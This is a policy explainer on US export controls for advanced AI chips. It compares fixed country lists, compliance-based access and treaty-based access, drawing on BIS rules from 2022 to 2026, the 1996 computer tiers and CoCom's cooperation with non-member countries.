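# Access to advanced AI chips by treaty, by compliance or by fixed country list

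## What decides who may buy an advanced AI chip?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before certain goods leave a country or change hands abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced artificial intelligence chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that a rival with enough computing power could use AI to develop weapons, break into computer networks and spread disinformation.

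A ban on sales to China does little by itself, because a Chinese company can try to buy the chips through a neighbouring country or rent time on them in a data centre there. So US officials also have to set terms for every other buyer. They can name the countries that get chips, look at how well a country or company guards the chips it has, or ask the buyer's government to sign an agreement first.

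### The chips and who designs them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does a great many of a neural network's multiplications and additions at once. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, covers the five largest designers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and Huawei is Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. The same paper puts the price of one Nvidia H100 at about $25,000. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year before.

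Two units of measure matter for the rules, the H100-equivalent and total processing performance (TPP). Epoch AI calculates the first by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US rules instead use TPP, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. Both measures are based on specification sheets, and chips' relative performance in real use can differ.

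The American lead extends beyond speed. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) write that Nvidia's H200 has more mature software, better networking across large clusters and more computing per watt than Huawei's Ascend chips, though the gap narrows when Chinese firms tune their own hardware and software closely together. Nvidia also ships more chips. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, while Huawei's Ascend shipments came to very roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents. Tang and Tran cite an estimate implying that Chinese factories will produce fewer than half a million H200-class chips in 2026.

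That shortage makes the US rules effective. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, sets out the old reasoning that controls work better when buyers cannot easily get the same goods elsewhere. At present, a company that cannot buy from American designers has few alternatives. If Huawei's output catches up, every scheme for rationing access will become somewhat less effective.

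### How US law reaches a chip abroad

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, so a chip can reach a buyer in Asia without passing through the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, still apply to it. They cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world, as well as foreign goods with more than a small, "de minimis" share of controlled US content. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that sellers can no longer rely on the de minimis allowance if they have reason to know that the AI chips in their goods will end up in a restricted data centre.

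The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR furthest abroad. It applies US law to goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, even if they contain no American parts. BIS created new versions of the rule in October 2022 (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors*, 2023) and two more in December 2024 (Fortnam, *New controls to deter China's chip advancements include extraterritorial measures*, 2024). The rule covered shipments by the German company Bosch, which sent about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software from outside the United States to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024 without the required licence. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*).

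The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) distinguish three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use without crossing a border. The seller's duties under the EAR continue even if the item stops in another country on the way. Applied Materials, a California maker of chip-making machines, shipped equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted company in China. The goods were worth about $126 million, and the penalty in February 2026 was twice their value, the most the statute allows.

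### When a seller needs a licence

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction or set of transactions. Whether a seller of AI chips needs one depends on where the chip is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

The first test is the destination. Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence for about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The second test is the buyer's parentage. Sellers need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it takes delivery. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, after what Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes as a period of ambiguity. The same rule applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Belarus, Cambodia,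 Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The third test is the use. Military uses have long needed a licence, and since November 2026 so have data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or a D:5 country.

A licence exception is a standing permission to sell without applying for a licence, open to anyone who meets its conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, had an exception for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the ceiling as 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

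If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS for a license, and the outcome depends heavily on BIS's default for that type of application. Under a presumption of denial, anyone may still apply, but officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default and weigh the buyer, the quantity and the safeguards. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. The default can differ for the same chip. Since January 2026, an application to export an H200 from the United States to China can get case-by-case review, but one to re-export it to China from a third country still meets a presumption of denial (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

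### One sale, from factory to user

A Malaysian company that wants Nvidia servers for a new data centre can buy them directly from Nvidia, from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or through middlemen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a middleman trade dominated by a few big distributors. They rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered all over the world.

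The chip is made in Taiwan, where Nvidia sells it to a server builder. That sale needs no licence if the builder has no parent in China or another D:5 country and nobody knows of a forbidden use, since Taiwan is not among the destinations that require one. The builder puts the chip in a server and sells it through a distributor to a reseller in Singapore, who sends it on to a data centre in Malaysia. Before 19 November 2026, neither the shipment to Singapore nor the one to Malaysia needed a licence under the same conditions. Both now do, because BIS has added Singapore and Malaysia to the destinations that require one. If the data centre belonged to an American company, the shipment to Malaysia would be exempt, subject to reporting.

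Diversion, the movement of a chip from an approved buyer, place or use to an unapproved one, can happen at any of these handovers. The reseller may sell to a shell company with a legitimate-looking address. The data centre may take delivery and ship the servers on to China a month later. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builder are liable for what a reseller does afterwards only if they had "knowledge" of the plan, but that they must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is liable too, even if it is foreign. US agencies describe this as "the law follows the goods", but they need a foreign government's help to inspect a foreign company's records, and smugglers can forge the shipping papers.

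A company in Beijing can also use servers in Malaysia over the internet, renting the computing power without ever holding the chips. This is called remote access. For years BIS took the view that such a service fell outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The November 2026 rule departs from that view for large volumes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre that takes on a big Chinese customer may now need permission for chips it installed long ago. Tang and Tran think that cloud use may be easier to trace than shipped servers, since providers meter it for billing and can cut a customer off. However, the billed customer may be a front for someone else.

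### Three designs

So the seller at each step needs an answer to one question: does this buyer qualify? Governments have three basic ways to supply it.

A **fixed country list** sets access by naming countries, with no stated test for moving a country up or down. **Compliance-based access** depends on a test of conduct, such as a country's export enforcement or a company's security and customer checks. **Treaty-based access** depends on whether the buyer's government has joined an agreement and keeps its terms. The agreement need not be legally binding.

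| | Fixed country list | Compliance-based access | Treaty-based access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers access | The name of the buyer's country, or of its parent company's country | A pass on a stated test of conduct | Membership of an agreement, and performance of its terms |
| Who judges | The exporting government, when it writes the list | The exporting government or an auditor it trusts, again and again | The parties to the agreement, or a body they set up |
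| How status changes | The exporting government amends the list | The country or company does better or worse on the test | The buyer's government joins, leaves or breaks the agreement |
| What evidence is needed | Proof of destination and ownership | Customer records, inspections, chip counts, enforcement statistics | Proof of membership, plus whatever shows that members keep their word |

Treaty-based access differs from an agreement among sellers. From 1949 to 1994, Western states coordinated their exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), an informal, closed group whose members agreed on what to withhold from others. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, admits states that meet set criteria if all existing members agree. Casey notes that compliance with its lists is voluntary. Membership in such a body could qualify a state to buy chips only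 if the exporting government wrote a rule tying licences to membership.

The boundary between a fixed list and a compliance test is harder to draw. Suppose a government publishes a list of countries that may buy AI chips and revises it every January, after reviewing the past year's records of smuggling cases, seizures and unanswered inspection requests. An exporter filling an order in March will see a fixed list, because only the country's presence on it matters, but a country that narrowly missed the list will see a compliance test, because a better record might get it on. The classification depends on whether the government has stated the test. If it has published a standard, such as removing any country that blocks more than two inspections in a year, access is compliance-based and the list only records the results. If officials review the records and then use their own discretion, it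 is a fixed list, however often they revise it, because no country can work out what it would have to do to qualify. If they consider only countries that have signed an inspection agreement, access is also partly treaty-based.

US rules often combine country lists, compliance conditions and agreements between governments. The October 2022 controls mainly targeted China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said it could tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block US checks on how they use the goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers by name, but governments in the middle tier could raise their chip allowance by up to 100% by making security commitments to Washington, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues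 Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured country group and cleared the Emirati government and certain vetted companies to receive AI chips without a licence. This was in line with a cooperation framework, not a ratified treaty, that the two countries had signed in May 2025.

### Timeline of the US rules

- **October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced chips, aimed mainly at China and Macau.
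- **October 2023:** BIS extends the licence requirement to more countries, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with three tiers of countries.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class exports to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
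- **March 2026:** US officials draft a new chip export rule, which BIS does not issue.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access, adds five countries to the licence requirement and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

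## How do fixed country lists work, and what do they do well?

In October 2022, BIS's new licence requirement for advanced AI chips covered one country, China. By January 2025, BIS had sorted every country into three tiers and capped the number of chips for most of them. Throughout, sellers started by finding out where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters, then looked up the terms.

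### The longer list of October 2023

BIS lengthened the list in October 2023 by using the EAR's existing groups of countries of concern. It required a licence for countries in groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), unless they also appeared in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. Israel (D:4) and Cyprus (D:5) were exempt for this reason, according to Akin's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). The law firm counts 24 newly listed countries in D:1 and D:4 and 22 under embargo, including China, for a total slightly above Legal 500's figure of about 40.

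The Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny licences for Macau and the embargoed countries. For the other 24 countries on the list, it presumed approval unless the buyer's parent company came from Macau or an embargoed country, so the licence requirement there mainly let the bureau see who was buying. The bureau justified the rules in its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) by saying that countries of concern had reportedly used third countries to obtain restricted goods.

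A presumption of approval did not guarantee a quick decision. US officials spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 while both sides waited for licences, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

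The earlier rules were based on the view that even a few chips were dangerous in the wrong country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also addressed the risk of large numbers of chips almost anywhere. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips running for months, so a government that decides where the big clusters go has a good deal of control over who can train such models.

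BIS also held that every export, even to an ally with strong export controls, adds some risk of theft or diversion. But it did not want to keep all the chips in the United States, because foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad. So BIS required a licence for every destination, with exceptions that it expected to let most trade through.

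The exceptions depended on the tier. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. All other countries were in the middle tier, so India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were on the same terms as Yemen.

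| Tier | Chips without an individual licence | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Top: the United States and 18 partners | No cap, if the buyer's parent is also from the top tier and the buyer certifies how it will use the chips | Presumption of approval |
| Middle: all other countries | 26.9 million TPP per company per year, about 1,700 H100s | Presumption of approval until the country reaches 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027; then denial |
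| Embargoed: Country Group D:5 and Macau | None of the most powerful data-centre chips | Presumption of denial |

Eligibility for the top-tier exception depended on where the buyer or its parent company was based as well as where the chips were going, so an Indian company could not use it to fill a data centre in Germany. Top-tier buyers also had to promise not to pass the chips on outside the tier and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. If a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send that promise to BIS.

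In the middle tier, the small-order exception covered only direct sales to the final owner. The national cap applied to chips sold under ordinary licences. The cap doubled for a government that made security commitments, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the doubled cap at roughly 100,000 high-end processors.

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment, if they met security conditions. A cloud company from the top tier could get one authorisation for data centres in all but the embargoed countries. It could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. If it was American, it also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US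 company with a million H100-equivalents could install up to 250,000 across the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in a single country.

A company from the middle tier could get a national authorisation, with an allowance for each country where it operated. The allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep such companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

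The rule also covered model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and presumed it would deny licences for countries outside the top tier. Chips were the larger part of the scheme because nobody could produce such weights without them.

### How a middle-tier country would fill its cap

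Poland was in the middle tier. If its buyers wanted only H100s, the national cap would equal 49,901 chips and the small-order ceiling 1,699, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

In 2025, ten Polish universities and start-ups each buy 1,500 chips under the small-order exception. These 15,000 chips don't count towards the cap. A telecoms company then gets a licence for 20,000, which leaves 29,901. In 2026, a Polish cloud company gets 25,000 more, which leaves 4,901.

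If a third company asks for 10,000 chips, BIS presumes approval for the first 4,901 and refuses the rest. The company can add 1,699 chips under the small-order exception in 2026 and another 1,699 in 2027, which leaves it 1,701 short. Waiting until 2028 may not help, because BIS has set no figure for the years after 2027.

The Polish government could make ample room for the order by giving Washington the assurances it wants, which would double the cap to 99,802. The company could also apply for validated status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a validated company has its own allowance, separate from the national one. At the end of 2026, that allowance would be about 270,000 H100s, more than five times the undoubled cap shared by all of Poland's unvalidated buyers. Or the company could rent computing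 power from an American cloud provider with validated status, whose chips in Poland would not count toward the national cap either.

The 50,000 figure limited what unvetted buyers in a country could get in total. Companies that passed a security check could go far beyond it, so the figure did not cap the country's computing power.

The number of chips allowed under the cap would also have fallen as chips got faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP equals about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, but Poland would have lost ground relative to the frontier. BIS raised the allowance for validated companies eightfold over the three years because it expected the largest clusters to grow that fast, but it left the national cap flat.

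### Why it was still a list

The AI Diffusion Rule had parts of all three designs. Validated status gave companies compliance-based access. The doubled cap gave governments a form of treaty-based access, though an assurance need not be a binding treaty. The boundary of the top tier made the scheme a fixed country list.

BIS said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their economies would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. But it published no measure of either quality and no procedure for countries to request a place on the list if they thought they qualified. Even a government that gave full assurances would have gone onto a separate list, with a doubled cap, rather than joining the 18. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also find no mention of countries moving from the middle tier to the top.

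CSIS suspects that officials applied a stricter, unpublished standard. BIS left Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal off the list, although all are in NATO. The think tank infers that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. If so, Polish officials could have improved their enforcement for years without knowing whether they were fixing the right problems.

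Nobody knows how the tiers would have worked in practice, because BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the agency promised a replacement. The most recent tiered list that the United States actually ran dates from the 1990s.

### The computer tiers of 1996

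In January 1996, the US government sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. It measured the computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The thresholds below come from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress.

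| Tier | Countries | Licence needed from January 1996 | Licence needed from August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No | No |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries at first, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 for military ones | Above 28,000 MTOPS |
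| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and others | Exports essentially prohibited | Exports essentially prohibited |

The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997. It is hard to say how much of that drop the tiers caused, because the government raised the licensing thresholds at the same time. Before 1996, most exports above 1,500 MTOPS needed a licence.

The government then had to keep raising the thresholds as computers got faster. By August 2000, the president had revised the computer controls five times in seven years, and a civilian buyer in tier 3 could buy without a licence a machine four times as fast as in 1996. The revisions still lagged behind the technology. Engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed in February 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from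 readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. GAO printed a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

In December 2000, GAO concluded that the system was ineffective. Buyers in countries of concern could get more computing power by clustering uncontrolled machines than the rules allowed them to buy in a single controlled one. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring this led to "a false sense of security". Clusters had limits at the time, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that they were harder to run than to build. But the necessary skills were available worldwide. A Commerce Department advisory committee had looked at three replacements for MTOPS, none of which solved the problem.

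GAO was criticizing what the government measured, not the use of country tiers. The threshold applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could stay under it on every purchase and still combine the machines into a supercomputer. Moving India to another tier would have changed the limit for a single machine but would not have limited clusters. A compliance test or a treaty that used the same measure would have failed in the same way.

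BIS mostly avoided this mistake in 2025 by adding up the TPP of all the chips each company or country received. A hundred small licensed orders counted as much against Poland's cap as one large order with the same total TPP. But the exception for small orders brought part of the problem back. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that a buyer could set up several shell companies and use each one's allowance. About 30 shell companies could collect 50,000 H100s in a year.

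BIS also still set a minimum for each chip. It controlled chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. It added the second test in 2023 to prevent workarounds. Ten chips just under 1,600 would still match the TPP of one H100, but they would need more power and more wiring between them, so combining weaker chips is probably less attractive than it was in 2000.

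The tiers outlasted MTOPS. The government merged tiers 1 and 2 in 2001, and BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in 2006. Twenty years later, the EAR text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still contained an instruction for exporters to attach a signed security plan to certain applications for "Computer Tier 3".

### The case for lists

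A list takes little work to run. The exporter checks the buyer's address and owner, and for most of the world those checks are enough. The alternatives take far more staff. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that making separate deals with each government would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the State and Commerce departments have the staff to handle. They think the result would be either bad bargains or a backlog that stopped exports by accident.

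Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's complexity came from its compliance parts. CSIS counts 19 separate requirements for a top-tier company that wanted validated status, while a French company buying for a data centre in France needed one certificate.

The second advantage is predictability, which BIS gave as a reason for publishing caps and allowances up to 2027. Someone planning a data centre needs to know years ahead whether the chips will be available, and a number in a regulation is easier to plan around than an official's judgement. But the number is useful only if the regulation is likely to stay in force. These caps were meant to last three years, and BIS abandoned them after four months.

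A list can also take effect quickly, since nobody has to inspect or negotiate anything first. The October 2023 rule came into force about a month after BIS released it. BIS also moved fast with the October 2022 controls because, it said, a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A compliance test would usually need a delay like that, because companies and governments have to prepare for it.

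Finally, a list works without the other government's help. BIS can refuse chips to North Korea without sending anyone there. This advantage is greatest for countries allowed no controlled chips, because any that turn up there are evidence of a breach. It is weaker for countries that may buy freely, because without inspections the exporting government is trusting the buyer. It nearly disappears for middle-tier countries, which BIS allowed a limited number of chips. To enforce those limits, BIS had to collect purchase orders, keep a running total for each country and demand certificates from buyers. The top and bottom tiers needed much less of this.

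### What a list misses

A list sorts buyers by country, so it treats a careful hospital and a careless reseller in the same city alike. The uniform cap was also crude because it ignored population. India and Iceland were both in the middle tier, so unvetted buyers in each country could together have about 50,000 H100s under licence, or around 34 per million people in India and 125,000 per million in Iceland. BIS made an exception for careful companies through validated status, which amounted to admitting that country alone was not enough to judge a buyer by.

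Lists are also slow to change, even though a government can write one quickly. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported that the Trump administration seemed ready to add controls on Malaysia and Thailand, which had become smuggling hotspots. BIS had taken a year to extend its first chip controls to the countries on the October 2023 list, and smugglers can move to an unlisted country much faster. Removing old rules takes time too. The AI Diffusion Rule's national caps were still in the published regulations in August 2026, more than a year after BIS stopped enforcing them.

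The third weakness is that a country gains nothing by improving. If Poland had doubled its customs inspections and prosecuted every smuggler it caught, its tier would have stayed the same. The most it could earn was a doubled cap, which depended on assurances to Washington rather than on its enforcement record. BIS aimed the rule's incentives mainly at companies. It wanted the low national caps to push buyers towards validated status, which brought large rewards. But only governments can run customs services and prosecute smugglers, and a scheme that rewards only companies gives them little reason to do either.

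### Keeping the tiers and widening the top one

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept much of this criticism but would keep the tiers because they see problems with the alternatives. Restricting exports to every country, including allies, would cut American companies off from foreign markets and from the electricity they need abroad. Lifting nearly all controls outside the embargoed countries would let smuggling continue and give away bargaining power. Negotiating a separate deal with every government would overwhelm the officials responsible. They predict that adding countries to the controls one at a time, as smuggling appears, would eventually lead the United States back to something like tiers.

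They would, however, redraw the tiers. The top tier would include all of the European Union, along with Israel, Switzerland and Iceland, which they regard as low-risk countries and good markets for American cloud companies. Several governments excluded from the top tier had complained. They would keep India in the middle tier with a higher cap, and drop the 7% limit for trusted cloud companies because the 25% limit and the security conditions already achieved most of its purpose. That would have helped Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit, according to CSIS.

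To make shell companies less useful, one proposal would cut the small-order exception to about 300 H100-equivalents a year. The limit would then double annually for three years as chips improve, reaching about 2,400, which is above the ceiling the proposal criticises. The protection would therefore be strongest at the start.

To supply the missing reward, they would tell governments that a move to the top tier is possible as part of a deal. They would not publish the exact conditions, because the United States could bargain harder without them. This would give Poland or India a reason to make an offer, but little guidance on what to reform before talks began.

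The wider top tier looks like the better-supported half of their proposal. It would remove caps from countries where the authors see little smuggling, and BIS would no longer have to count chips there. It would also make the ownership check more important. With 38 partners free of caps instead of 18, a Chinese buyer would have more places to set up a company with a local owner on paper, and officials can't tell from a country list who is behind such a company.

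## How can a government earn access by its own export controls?

Finland gained easier access to American technology by enforcing export controls well. It took part in Third Country Cooperation, CoCom's programme for non-member governments, and agreed to control what its companies sold on to the Soviet bloc. Because of that agreement, the US government gave it eight forms of easier access between August 1987 and July 1989. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, Poland could not earn a place in the top tier by enforcing its export laws well.

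### What CoCom wanted from outsiders

CoCom's members could agree to withhold a computer from the Soviet Union, but that achieved little if Soviet buyers could get a similar one in Austria or Singapore. In 1984 the United States persuaded its partners to start approaching such countries. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of US export controls by the country's scientific academies, gives the five elements that CoCom considered essential:

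1. **Import certificates and delivery verification.** The buyer's government promises before shipment that the goods will not go on to a forbidden country, and later confirms that they arrived.
2. **Control of re-exports.** The government stops traders from passing on controlled goods that came from CoCom countries.
3. **Control of home-made goods.** It applies the same limits to equivalent products from its own factories.
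4. **Cooperation in checks.** It helps foreign officials to look into a buyer before they grant a licence, and to find the goods after delivery.
5. **Enforcement cooperation.** It helps to investigate violations, and it polices free-trade zones and goods in transit.

Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act required officials to give favourable licensing terms to countries whose export controls were comparable in practice to those of CoCom members. Officials granted these benefits in stages as a country put the five elements in place. The table gives the dates of the official notices.

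| Benefit | Finland | Switzerland | Austria | Sweden | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive goods without an individual licence | 26 Aug 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 | 1 Dec 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 21 Oct 1987 |
| Sales to government agencies without one | 15 Nov 1988 | 28 Aug 1987 | 1 Dec 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 21 Oct 1987 |
| Sales to state-controlled companies without one | 15 Nov 1988 | 28 Aug 1987 | – | 17 July 1987 | – |
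| Licence decisions in 15 days, or 30 if extended | 26 Aug 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 | 1 March 1988 | – | – |
| Re-export of less sensitive goods to China without US approval | 15 Nov 1988 | 28 Aug 1987 | 1 Dec 1987 | – | – |
| More goods under bulk "distribution" licences | 15 Nov 1988 | 20 June 1986 | – | – | – |
| Goods that CoCom did not review in full, without an individual licence | 11 July 1989 | 11 July 1989 | – | – | – |
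| Re-export to CoCom countries without US approval | 7 July 1989 | 7 July 1989 | – | – | – |

A ninth benefit, a general licence for trade within CoCom, was still a draft in December 1990, and no outsider was eligible for it.

South Korea moved more slowly. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989. US officials planned to grant the first two benefits, licence-free sales to government agencies and faster decisions, in late 1990. Further benefits depended on how South Korea carried out the agreement.

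Countries could receive benefits without signing a formal agreement. Finland, Switzerland and Austria ran their controls under informal arrangements, yet all three did better than Singapore, which signed in 1987 and received two benefits. The scheme was therefore closer to access by compliance than to access by treaty. But US officials also used the benefits as bargaining tools, so access did not depend on conduct alone.

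Under a stricter test in the same Act, the president had to certify countries whose export controls met certain standards, and the United States could then no longer restrict most exports to them. By the 1991 review, the executive branch had not certified any country, not even a CoCom member.

### Why the scheme worked only in part

Most of the rewards were worth little because US licensing for these countries was already quick. The National Academies thought that only four benefits had significant value: the wider distribution licence, the freedom to re-export, the general licence for goods that CoCom did not fully review, and the unfinished licence for trade within CoCom. Sweden and Singapore had received none of the four, and Austria had received one.

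Other CoCom members offered no reward. Most of them rarely restricted sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc, and they lacked the staff to treat those countries differently from one another. A company in Singapore that wanted a German machine could expect much the same terms whether or not its government cooperated.

Countries lost little by refusing to cooperate. Taiwan had no agreement, no formal system of export controls and none of the benefits that cooperating countries received. Yet in 1989 the United States approved 4,960 licences for Taiwan and rejected 12, according to Commerce Department figures reproduced by the National Academies. That is a rejection rate of 0.24%, compared with 0.23% for Singapore and 0.75% for Austria, which were both cooperating. Taiwanese buyers waited 17 business days on average, while buyers in the cooperating countries waited 9 to 13. The approved licences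 for Taiwan were worth $12.1 billion, more than those for South Korea, Singapore, Austria and Finland combined, so cutting Taiwan off would have hurt American sellers badly. The National Academies called the US threat to restrict exports to countries that didn't cooperate "hollow".

These figures probably understate the reward somewhat, because the statistics leave out sales that no longer need a licence. Between 1987 and 1989 the number of approved licences fell by about a third for Finland and Switzerland and by 40% for Austria, but rose slightly for Taiwan and by about a quarter for South Korea. Cooperation may well have saved Finnish and Swiss buyers a lot of paperwork, although changes in trade could explain part of the difference.

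When incentives were weak, governments did only some of what CoCom wanted. An earlier National Academies study, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, found that none of the agreements up to then came close to meeting the full US criteria. The European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries but mostly left out their own products. The 1991 review found that some governments were more willing than others to enforce the rules. It had to rely on officials' accounts of the agreements because the State Department refused access to the texts.

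Cooperating governments had no vote in CoCom, but they had to enforce its list and submit their most sensitive export cases through a member. The National Academies expected them to tolerate this less as their industries advanced.

The 1991 review proposed that CoCom, which closed in 1994, should itself certify countries with adequate controls, and that all its members should then trade with those countries without licences. It also proposed giving cooperating countries observer status or membership, and asking all members to control re-exports from countries that refused to cooperate. These changes would have increased both the reward for cooperating and the penalty for refusing.

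### Matching the American list item by item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revived the idea in September 2024 for a different set of goods. It began to require a licence worldwide for certain quantum computers, chip-making tools and metal 3D printers, but created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for sales to countries that control the same items themselves. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires "equivalent technical parameters", so a country's rules have to cover the same machines at the same performance levels.

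The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges each item separately and publishes the results in a table. The 2 December 2024 version, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), has 26 entries and lists 14 foreign countries. Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for every entry from the start. Germany qualified for quantum computers but not for metal 3D printers. The Netherlands joined on 2 December and qualified for all 26 entries at once. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not listed.

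A government can prepare for this test much more easily than for section 5(k), because it can read the American thresholds and copy them into its own regulations. But the standard covers only the text of those regulations, so Italy does not have to inspect a shipment or prosecute anyone to qualify.

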